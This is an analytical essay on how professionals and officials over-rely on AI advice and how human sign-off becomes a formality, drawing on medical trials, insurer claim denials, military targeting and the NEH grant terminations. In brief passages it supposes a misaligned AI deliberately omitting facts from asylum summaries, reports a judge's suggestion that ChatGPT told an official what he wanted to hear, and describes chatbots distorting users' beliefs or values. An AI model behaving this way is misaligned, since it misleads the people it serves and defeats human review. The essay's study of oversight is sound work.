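The pathology figure is much lower than those for the radiologists partly because its denominator is different. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and those in which the expert was wrong at first, and nobody could have made this kind of error in either. Dratsch and colleagues counted only the mammograms with wrong advice. The last column of the table spreads each fall over all 40 cases, which makes it roughly comparable with the pathology figure. More than half of the pathology experts had over 15 years' experience, so the fairer comparison is between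 their 7% and the 11% for very experienced radiologists. That gap is much smaller than it first appears.

Rosbach and colleagues do not report how many times the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% line, so the exact rate for wrong advice alone is unknown. Their appendix allows a rough estimate. In 234 assessments, the AI's figure was further from the truth than the expert's first estimate. If all 38 wrong reversals were among these, the rate is 16%. The true rate is probably higher, because many of those 234 AI figures must have been on the right side of 25%.

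The missing count also weakens Rosbach and colleagues' remark that pathologists seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted them. If pathologists and the AI disagreed about the line 150 times, for example, the pathologists switched in 45% of those cases.

However, the AI may not have caused some of the 67 reversals. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells are notoriously inconsistent, and no group made a second estimate without advice, so nobody knows how many experts would have reversed their judgement without the AI.

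The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. But the reversals at the 25% line, where an error can lead to the wrong treatment, did slightly more harm than good. A hospital that tracked only the average error would miss that harm.

### Language models with planted errors

A language model can explain its diagnosis in fluent prose, unlike a tool that gives only a category or percentage. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that such explanations make wrong advice more persuasive, but found no study that tested this directly.

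*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether 44 physicians in Pakistan would catch a language model's errors. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the other group's had errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

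Physicians offered error-free advice from ChatGPT scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. The flawed-advice group still received sound advice in half its cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the cases where they appeared, the drop in those cases was about twice as large: 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. Even these figures understate the effect on physicians who consulted ChatGPT, because only about 70% in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

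As with the mammograms, the comparison group received correct advice, so the result doesn't show how doctors perform without any. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians that did compare doctors with and without AI advice. All of them had their usual reference sources, and some also had a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

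The physicians therefore got only about an eighth of the improvement available to them. Some may have rejected good advice. Others may never have received it, since the quality of a model's answer depends on the question. The physicians mostly did not use the model's good advice, which is the opposite of the failure in Pakistan. The two trials differ in too many ways to show why they failed in opposite ways, but training doctors to use a model could plausibly make them follow more of its advice, both good and bad.

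The benefit was clearer when physicians had to choose tests and treatments than when they had to name a disease. In another trial, which NEJM Clinician summarises, 92 physicians worked through five complex cases based on real patients. Those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone.

Written cases cannot show what happens to patients. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in an ethics review of reliance on computerised decision support, cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which such systems improved both patients' care and their outcomes. But Roy and colleagues cite a large study by Fenton and colleagues of one long-established kind of software, which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Screening was less accurate with the software than without it, with an area under the curve of 0.871 compared with 0.919.

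### Advice that is hard to check

A doctor who sees a drug interaction alert often knows something that isn't in the database, such as that the patient has taken both drugs for years. A radiologist who receives a suggested category has only the same image the software analyzed. To check the suggestion, she must repeat the whole task, and if her answer differs, she has no obvious way to tell which is wrong. She may also worry about how a jury would judge her for rejecting advice that turned out to be right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify independently.

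Janhonen and colleagues describe how advice can become a decision. Suppose software recommends sending a patient home with physiotherapy, based on more factors than anyone could review in the time available. The clinician can accept the recommendation but cannot really assess it. They call this "decision substitution" and argue that vendors sell it as decision support. In their example, the patient cannot walk even on level ground and lives up several flights of stairs, which is missing from the software's data. A clinician who has talked to the patient can catch that error without understanding the software, but one who sees only the file, as an insurer's reviewing physician may, probably will not.

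AI advice might be easier to check when the model shows its reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade-press report, describes an experiment in which radiologists were given GPT-4's advice, including its errors. Those who saw a step-by-step rationale were more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis alone or a ranked list of five. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, perhaps because a reader can find an argument convincing without being able to test it.

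Doctors can also catch more errors when they are shown which advice may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of its advice based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. They may have examined the flagged cases more closely, or they may have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. If they deferred to the traffic light, their accuracy would depend on the three other models.

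### Experience, and what its loss would do

Experience gave the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study only limited protection against bad AI advice. Rosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern among pathologists. They measured reliance with a version of the weight on advice that always falls between 0 and 1. The average was about 0.5, and pathologists with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five years, other things being equal. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that more experienced doctors may also reject more good advice.

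Computer advice can still harm skilled readers' performance the most. Povyakalo and colleagues, cited by Roy and colleagues, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised the share of cancers found by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from harmless images, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. This is compatible with the protective effect of experience. The best readers have more to lose if they trust an unmarked image, because they find cancers that the software misses, many of which a weak reader would have missed anyway.

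Doctors may not notice when they defer to AI. Janhonen and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which AI made clinicians more accurate overall, but nearly half of the errors they made while using it were linked to its misleading advice. In interviews, all the clinicians denied having been misled. Asking staff whether they defer to AI is therefore a poor way to find out.

If regular use of AI wears down a doctor's skill, she has more reason to defer to it and is less able to notice its errors. Dratsch and colleagues' figures suggest that a hospital could easily overlook this loss of skill. When the AI's advice was right, radiologists at all three experience levels were almost equally accurate, at 80% to 82%. Their accuracy differed clearly by experience only when the advice was wrong.

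Suppose a department reads 1,000 mammograms with an AI system that is wrong on 50 of them, and its very experienced readers decline to the level of moderately experienced ones. Based on Dratsch and colleagues' figures, the department's overall accuracy would fall by only about 2 percentage points, from 80.5% to 78.5%. But the readers would correctly categorize 12 of the 50 mammograms that the system got wrong, down from 23.

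This calculation compares different people, and a radiologist who falls out of practice after 20 years may not become like one with less experience. A better study would follow the same doctors before and after they start using AI, and test them without it. Doctors who train with the software from the start may never acquire the skill that lets today's most experienced radiologists reject almost half of its wrong suggestions.

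## When does human sign-off become a formality?

Rubber-stamp sign-off is human approval given without an examination that could have led to a refusal. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion has usually at least looked at the image, but in some offices the person who signs has looked at nothing. A high follow rate doesn't prove that sign-off is a rubber stamp, because a reviewer may carefully study 100 sound recommendations and approve them all. Nor do a few rejections prove that the review is real, because a reviewer who opens no files could reject five at random to seem diligent.

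### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

To stop a bad recommendation, a reviewer needs time to examine it, information that would reveal the fault, the competence to recognise the fault and permission to act on it. If one is missing, the other three can't make up for it. An insurer's doctor won't find a fact that nobody recorded, however long she studies the file. The online workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment missed most of the errors that they needed to understand the accounting rules to spot. A clerk who finds a mistake can't stop the recommendation if her supervisor makes her sign anyway.

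Few employers forbid staff outright from rejecting a system's advice, but some discourage it. Virginia limits overrides, for example, and the Polish ministry issued warnings to counsellors.

The chance that a reviewer stops a wrong recommendation is the product of the probabilities of the four conditions. Suppose she has time to examine every case. The fault is visible in the file for 90% of wrong recommendations, she recognises it in 80% of those, and she acts on 90% of the faults she recognises. She then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65%, of wrong recommendations. If she has time for only one case in ten, she stops only 6.5%. Training her to recognise every visible fault would raise that to just 8.1%, because she would still leave nine cases in ten unexamined.

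The conditions also affect each other, since a reviewer who knows she won't be allowed to refuse has little reason to look. Even when all four are met, a bored or trusting reviewer may still sign without reading.

### One minute a case

Whether a reviewer has enough time is the easiest condition to check from outside, because it requires only counting cases and timing the work. A reviewer who must clear 420 cases in a seven-hour day has one minute for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can examine at most 42 cases, or 10%, and has no time to open the other 378. Examining them all would take ten reviewers.

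How she chooses the 42 matters. Suppose 21 of the 420 recommendations are wrong. A random 42 will contain about two of them. She could instead spend half the day skimming every case for 30 seconds and the other half fully examining the 21 that look most doubtful. If half of the errors are in that group, she will see about ten. A quick look can therefore be useful, provided that errors are visible at a glance.

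### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described claim reviews at the American health insurer Cigna that took so little time in total that dividing it differently could not have made them adequate. Insurance rules in many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors signed the denials in batches.

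According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. In that time, they could have done ten-minute checks on about 600 claims, or one in 500.

Former employees said the doctors didn't see the patients' files, so they lacked information as well as time. They were presumably competent to judge the claims. The investigation does not report that Cigna forbade them to approve a flagged claim, but Cigna did send them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

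In one case, Cigna refused to pay for a Maryland man's $350 vitamin D test, calling it medically unnecessary even though it had confirmed that he had a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An independent reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The 1.2-second figure comes from documents that journalists saw. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers and has not offered a different figure.

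Two Cigna members have since sued the company in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. Their complaint also cites the 1.2-second figure, but they may have taken it from the news reports.

### A target of 1% at UnitedHealth

The dispute over UnitedHealth, another large American insurer, is partly about whether staff were allowed to disagree with a prediction tool. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, nH Predict, which projects how many days of rehabilitation an older patient will need. The health news outlet STAT claimed that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the projection, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. An employee who added a day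 because she thought the patient needed it would miss the goal, however much time and information she had. If the goal applied to the average over many patients, she could extend one stay only by shortening others.

A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth company that owns naviHealth, denied that the tool decides coverage. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the spokesperson described it as a guide that helps families and care providers understand what care a patient may need, and said staff decide coverage using the federal Medicare agency's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But calling the tool a guide doesn't show how much it influences staff. Judging that requires knowing how often staff departed from its projections and what happened to those who did.

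The courts may eventually bring that evidence out. Families of two deceased patients sued in 2023, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let some of their claims proceed. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting at least part of the request in six of seven categories (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The order lets the plaintiffs investigate whether UnitedHealth designed the tool to replace doctors' judgement but does not decide the merits, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) points out.

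In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about which defences UnitedHealth could raise. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company wanted to add a defence more than a year after the deadline. The 1% goal and the claim that the tool overrode doctors remain allegations.

### Twenty seconds a target

Military reviewers may have as little time as Cigna's doctors, and their mistakes are irreversible. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants whom it could kill. They relied on six intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University, and reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, early in the war the army gave officers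 sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the software had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence.

One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. An officer making this check could reject a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but would still approve a man marked by mistake. Sign-off can thus be a formality for every kind of error except the one the reviewer checks for.

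An officer said that he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, 60 targets would take 20 minutes. If his account is accurate, the number of targets alone did not force him to hurry. He may have had other work, or the army may not have asked him to look longer.

Israel's military, the IDF, rejects this account. In a statement published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It says that a human analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike after assessing each case. It also says that a person's presence in the database cannot be the sole basis for an attack.

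Much of the army's statement describes what the rules require, so it could be accurate even if officers rushed their checks. But the army and the officers disagree about whether checking was required. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. The 20-second figure therefore remains an allegation by anonymous officers, and it conflicts with the procedures the army describes.

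### The school in Minab

The most detailed reporting from 2026 concerns an American strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school on 28 February, the first day of the US war with Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff prepare targets.

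The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, as of late November 2026, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation. The available account of what went wrong comes mostly from officials who described the investigation anonymously.

They said that the order for an overwhelming assault, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, left less time to finalise the target list. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such lists, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting. The total does not show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and planners choose fixed targets in advance.

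The reviewers also lacked information. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that intelligence analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Nobody from the specialist civilian-protection teams reviewed the site. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon ended its wider programme for reducing civilian harm.

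Some staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports Palantir's response that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, these staff approved targets believing Maven had checked for problems that Palantir says it was not responsible for finding.

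In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blame the Minab strike on the human analysts who maintained the target lists. The compound had probably been on a list for years, and a reviewer with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it. Nothing in the reporting shows that AI chose the school. The strike is evidence that human approval can fail as a safeguard, but the bad information the reviewers approved seems to have come from people.

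### Did someone decide anyway?

One can accept that a reviewer was a rubber stamp and still deny that the software decided anything. On this view, her superiors made the decision earlier, when they chose the rule she applies. The superior in Aghion and Tirole's model does something similar when she deliberately gives up her say over small matters.

Cigna's documents support this reply. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. In a presentation, the company forecast that listing the test would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and it acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. A former executive said the legal department had earlier approved the whole system.

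Dahl's measure of power, M, is close to 1 for those 17,800 claims, because Cigna would have paid them if the test had not been on the list. The power belongs to the people who wrote the list. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, defends it by saying that it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

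This reply works best when superiors can read the rule and predict what it will do, so it is weaker for a statistical system. Sources cited by Ynetnews said that Israeli intelligence checked a random sample of Lavender's output, concluded that it was 90% accurate, and then approved its extensive use. If that is true and the figure held for all 37,000 people it flagged, the army accepted about 3,700 mistakes. Whoever approved the system decided how many errors to tolerate without judging whether any particular person was a militant.

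The reply fails at Minab. Superiors chose the pace of the campaign and cut the staff who might have slowed it, but nothing suggests that they chose to bomb a school. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. The lack of a real review defeated the policy at Minab, though it had made Cigna's policy cheaper to carry out.

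Even at Cigna, the superiors decided only on the rule. They did not consider whether a particular patient had an unusual reason for a test, which is the kind of fact individual review is meant to catch. They could have learned about wrong denials from appeals, but Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal. If patients with a good case appeal no more often than the rest, 19 out of 20 wrong denials would go unappealed. Managers could then know how much the rule saves without knowing how often it is wrong.

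## How much do officials, executives and professionals rely on language-model advice?

Most of the systems described so far do one job, such as scoring defendants or flagging insurance claims, and do it for every case. Language models, which spread through offices from 2023, give advice on any question in fluent prose. An official can ask one whether an applicant's story is consistent, what the law requires or how to word a refusal, without anyone first having to commission a system or set a cutoff.

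This makes reliance much harder to measure. Kentucky's risk tool left a score for each defendant it assessed, so a researcher could compare the advice with the decisions. A chatbot gives advice only when somebody asks, sometimes through a private account, and the agency's files may contain no record of it. Without a list of those requests, nobody can calculate how often people followed or overrode the advice. The answers are also harder to classify, because a reply that gives three points on each side and suggests further enquiries is compatible with almost any decision.

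The person who asks also has more influence over the advice. The wording of a question can change a chatbot's answer, and someone who dislikes the first answer can ask again. If an official keeps asking until she gets a yes, her decision will always match the last answer, although the advice may not have changed her decision. If she instead types that she is inclined to refuse a claim and asks whether she has missed anything, the transcript records her opinion before the advice. A researcher needs that opinion to calculate a switch rate, and a bail court's file doesn't include it. But someone has to keep the transcript and let others see it, which took a lawsuit in the best-documented case so far.

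### Yes or no on a thousand research grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the American federal agency that funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. A federal judge's ruling on the terminations a year later, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes in detail how officials chose which grants to end.

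The NEH already relied heavily on advisers who had no power to decide. Outside experts review each application, staff make recommendations, a council of private citizens reviews them, and the agency's chair decides. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs accept the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trust the expert review. In about 20 years at the agency, he could recall it ending only a couple of grants, and the ones he described involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

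In March 2025 two advisers, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut federal spending. Neither had experience of government, grant administration or the humanities. The president had ordered agencies to stop funding work connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff had therefore rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection with these subjects.

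Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to end among those the staff had marked not applicable. He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

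ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry influenced city governments, an edition of ancient Roman laws, repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a museum exhibition about whaling. It also answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read war literature, because it "focuses on veterans".

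The wording of the question explains some of these answers, because almost any project about people relates "at all" to diversity. ChatGPT also had only a short description to go on. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and so supplied them. That is plausible, but nobody tested it by asking the question in neutral words, and ChatGPT did answer no for some grants.

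Fox copied the answers and explanations word for word into the spreadsheets from which he prepared the final list. He called them an "intermediary step". But neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. When lawyers questioned him about individual labels, he defended them. For example, he agreed that a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the American Civil War, counted as DEI because it focused on "a singular race". It is hard to tell from his testimony whether he judged each grant himself and agreed with ChatGPT's answers, or deferred to them.

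Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, had the formal authority. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had produced the explanations, and he later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the task. He noticed that some of the explanations made no sense, and in an email on 1 April he asked Fox to spare any grant whose stated reason showed no connection with DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his request. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency.

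On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She also permanently blocked the government from enforcing them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026).

The government had argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and adopted the answers, so the classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who submits invented citations and then blames ChatGPT.

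She also rejected the claim that DOGE had only been advising the NEH. In another case, the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". At the NEH, however, its staff overruled the objections of McDonald, the official they were supposed to advise. This differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, where the superior can always refuse. Fox had told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to stay on its side. Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

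### Would the grants have survived without ChatGPT?

*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) overstates ChatGPT's role when it says that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's answers wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government ended because of a DEI label, and the final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with ratings by NEH staff.

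Her figures also give a rough idea of how much difference the label made. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared about 40 from the Biden years. If the counts cover the same set of grants, about 420 of those listed for cancellation had no DEI label. Cavanaugh testified that no grant related to DEI could be kept, so all the spared grants must have lacked the label.

| | Labelled DEI | Not labelled DEI |
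|---|---|---|
| To cancel | 1,057 | about 420 |
| Spared | 0 | about 40 |
| Share to cancel | 100% | about 91% |

On these numbers, Dahl's M for the label is only about 0.09, although DOGE seems to have followed the label every time. The comparison is crude because the two groups of grants differed in other ways, but further evidence also suggests that most of the labelled grants were in danger anyway. On the day he first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years and wrote that the remaining money could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald understood the aim to be "a clean slate".

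ChatGPT's label may have mattered more at the start. Wolfson testified that the review first looked for grants connected with DEI, and that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear they were also looking for grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. A yes from ChatGPT could have ended a grant in mid-March that the wider policy would have ended by April anyway.

This is consistent with the finding that the government ended the 1,057 grants because of the label. McMahon had to decide on what grounds officials acted, whereas Dahl's measure depends on what they would have done without the label. They might have found another reason to end the grants.

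Within three weeks, two people who knew nothing about the humanities had used ChatGPT to produce written explanations for cancelling a large number of grants, one for each grant. Those explanations helped to defeat the government in court, because many of them referred to little except the race, religion or sex of the people a project was about. Ascher notes that such direct evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases.

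The evidence nearly stayed hidden because the government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned generative AI. The judge ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more. The termination letters cited the president's agenda and carried the acting chairman's name, so they would not have revealed the use of AI either. Most decisions never face a lawsuit of this size, so anyone who reads only the official file is unlikely to learn whether a chatbot contributed.

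### Summaries of asylum interviews

British asylum caseworkers use language models with their employer's approval, which should make their reliance easier to study. The Home Office provides two tools built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. One summarises the transcript of an applicant's interview, and the other is a chat-style search tool that answers questions about the ministry's policy information on applicants' home countries. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights campaign Open Rights Group.

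The Home Office piloted both tools before introducing them everywhere. Open Rights Group reports that the ministry's evaluation found that 9% of the pilot summaries were inaccurate or left out information, and that the ministry removed these from the pilot. Among caseworkers, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries and 5% were not confident that the search tool was accurate.

Removing the faulty summaries protected the applicants in the pilot, but it probably also removed the most useful evidence. How often caseworkers notice that a summary is wrong matters most for later applicants, and a pilot can't measure that without wrong summaries.

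From April to July 2026, Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries that the tool produced. At that rate, they would check 30 summaries in a batch of 10,000, and if 9% of the batch were faulty, they would see about three of the 900 faulty ones. Checks on this scale can help the Home Office estimate how often the tool fails, but they cannot protect individual applicants.

Open Rights Group also found that the error rate in these checks was higher than in the pilot. How worrying that is depends on the number of checks and how the experts chose the cases. With only 30 random checks and a true error rate of 9%, one to five faulty summaries (3% to 17%) would be unsurprising. A few hundred checks would give a much more precise estimate.

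The caseworker therefore has to provide nearly all the protection, by comparing the summary with the transcript. Checking every summary would use up most of the time the summaries save. If she checks only when something looks odd, she will catch a garbled summary but miss a fluent one that leaves out a fact.

For instance, an applicant might mention near the end of a long interview that the police had questioned her brother about her. If the summary omits this, the caseworker may refuse her claim, concluding that the authorities have shown no interest in her. Counting overrides could not reveal this, whether the AI left the detail out by accident or, if misaligned, deliberately. The applicant would be the person most likely to spot the gap, but the Home Office does not tell applicants that it has used AI to summarise their case.

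Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, so it has an interest in making them look bad. Its figures are more reliable than that might suggest, because they come from the ministry's evaluation, ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information responses. Its broader conclusions need more care. For example, its claim that the summaries have no quality assurance is hard to reconcile with the few expert checks it also describes.

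The Home Office has answered many of Open Rights Group's questions, partly through two members of Parliament who put them to ministers. But it refused to release the instructions it gives the model or details of staff training. The group says that ministers' letters and freedom of information responses contradict each other about the training, the testing and how mature the tools are.

A fairly simple experiment would show more than any of these documents. The ministry could take a few hundred closed cases, give some caseworkers the summary and others the full transcript, and compare how often each group would grant asylum. If the transcript group granted 45% of claims and the summary group 40%, using summaries would lead caseworkers to refuse an extra one in 20 applicants.

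### Ministers and their departments

Most evidence of politicians' own chatbot use comes from isolated reports. Tech.eu reports that Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, used ChatGPT for policy advice and asked it which podcasts he should appear on. His questions don't show whether the advice changed what he did.

His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, have not used chatbots for ministerial business since they took office in September 2025, according to a freedom of information response. Narayan has privately used ChatGPT for "core research" and background information, and Kendall told the BBC that she uses AI "personally rather than at work". A politician's private and official use can be hard to separate, because a minister may read up on a subject with a chatbot at home, make a decision about it at work the next day, and truthfully report no official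 use.

Advice from AI can also reach ministers who don't use chatbots themselves. The British government told Tech.eu that AI tools support the work ministers direct, while ministers make the final decisions. One such tool, Consult, helped analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. No minister could read that many responses, so ministers would rely on a summary with or without AI. If officials using Consult list the same complaints in the same order as they would have by hand, the tool has saved time without changing what ministers are told.

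The Irish Times collected parliamentary answers in which Irish ministers described their departments' AI rules in unusual detail. Most of the departments that described a policy do not let AI write official documents. The Department of Finance, for example, tells staff to use AI only as an aid and not to generate government memos, speeches or parliamentary answers with it. The Department of Transport forbids AI drafts of parliamentary answers but allows AI first drafts of some other documents. The Department of Health bars generative AI from official work without an approved case for using it.

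Other departments are more open to AI advice. The Department of Enterprise lets staff use AI for research, first drafts and "supporting decision making", but they must make their own value judgements and remain "100 per cent responsible" for the result. The Department of Public Expenditure has given Microsoft's Copilot Chat to all its staff, who may use it for background research.

These rules mainly control who writes the final text, but advice can settle a decision before anyone starts writing. Suppose an official asks a chatbot how other countries subsidise rents, picks the best of the four schemes it lists and writes the memo herself. She has followed the rule against AI-written documents. But if the chatbot left out a fifth scheme that she would have preferred, it has still changed her recommendation, and reviewing her own text will not reveal the omission.

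Disclosure rules could help, but they too tend to cover the text. The Department of Children requires staff to disclose when AI has generated content. The Department of Enterprise goes a little further and asks its staff to be transparent about any significant use. None of the rules that The Irish Times describes requires staff to keep their chatbot conversations, so a department could know that an official had used a chatbot but be unable to find out what advice she received. The rules also show what departments permit, which may differ from what staff do.

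### Mistakes that leave a trace

Some reliance on language models comes to light because the models make things up. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five instances in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents and embarrassed governments. McMahon notes that courts have also sanctioned lawyers for citing invented cases in their briefs.

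An invented reference in a signed document is good evidence that nobody looked it up before signing. But counting these cases is a poor way to measure how often people rely on AI, because they reveal only one kind of error. If a chatbot cites real studies but misjudges which of them matter, there is no fake reference for a reader to find. The number of known cases also depends on how many people check, and an opposing lawyer has a stronger motive to check a brief than most readers have to check a government report.

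A fake citation in a document does not show that AI changed the signer's position. A lawyer who has already settled on an argument may ask a chatbot only for cases that support it. He has relied on the chatbot recklessly for evidence, but he would have made the same argument without it.

Executives leave even fewer traces of relying on AI, since no opponent searches their internal memos for invented sources. Surveys by companies that sell AI are weak evidence, because those companies benefit from showing that others already trust their products. Even honest answers may be wrong, since executives may be as unaware of their deference as the clinicians Janhonen and colleagues describe.

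An experiment would be more informative. Researchers could have executives forecast next month's sales and compare how much weight the executives give to advice from a chatbot and from a colleague. They could then check the forecasts against actual sales to see whether following the advice helped.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

AI companies can see what their users ask, so they hold much of the evidence that employers lack. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool designed to protect privacy to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave the user "situationally disempowered", which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically the user's own, or acting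 against the user's values.

They illustrate this with someone who must decide whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature, against her own values. Or she could be short of time and ask it to draft a public comment, which then fails to express her position.

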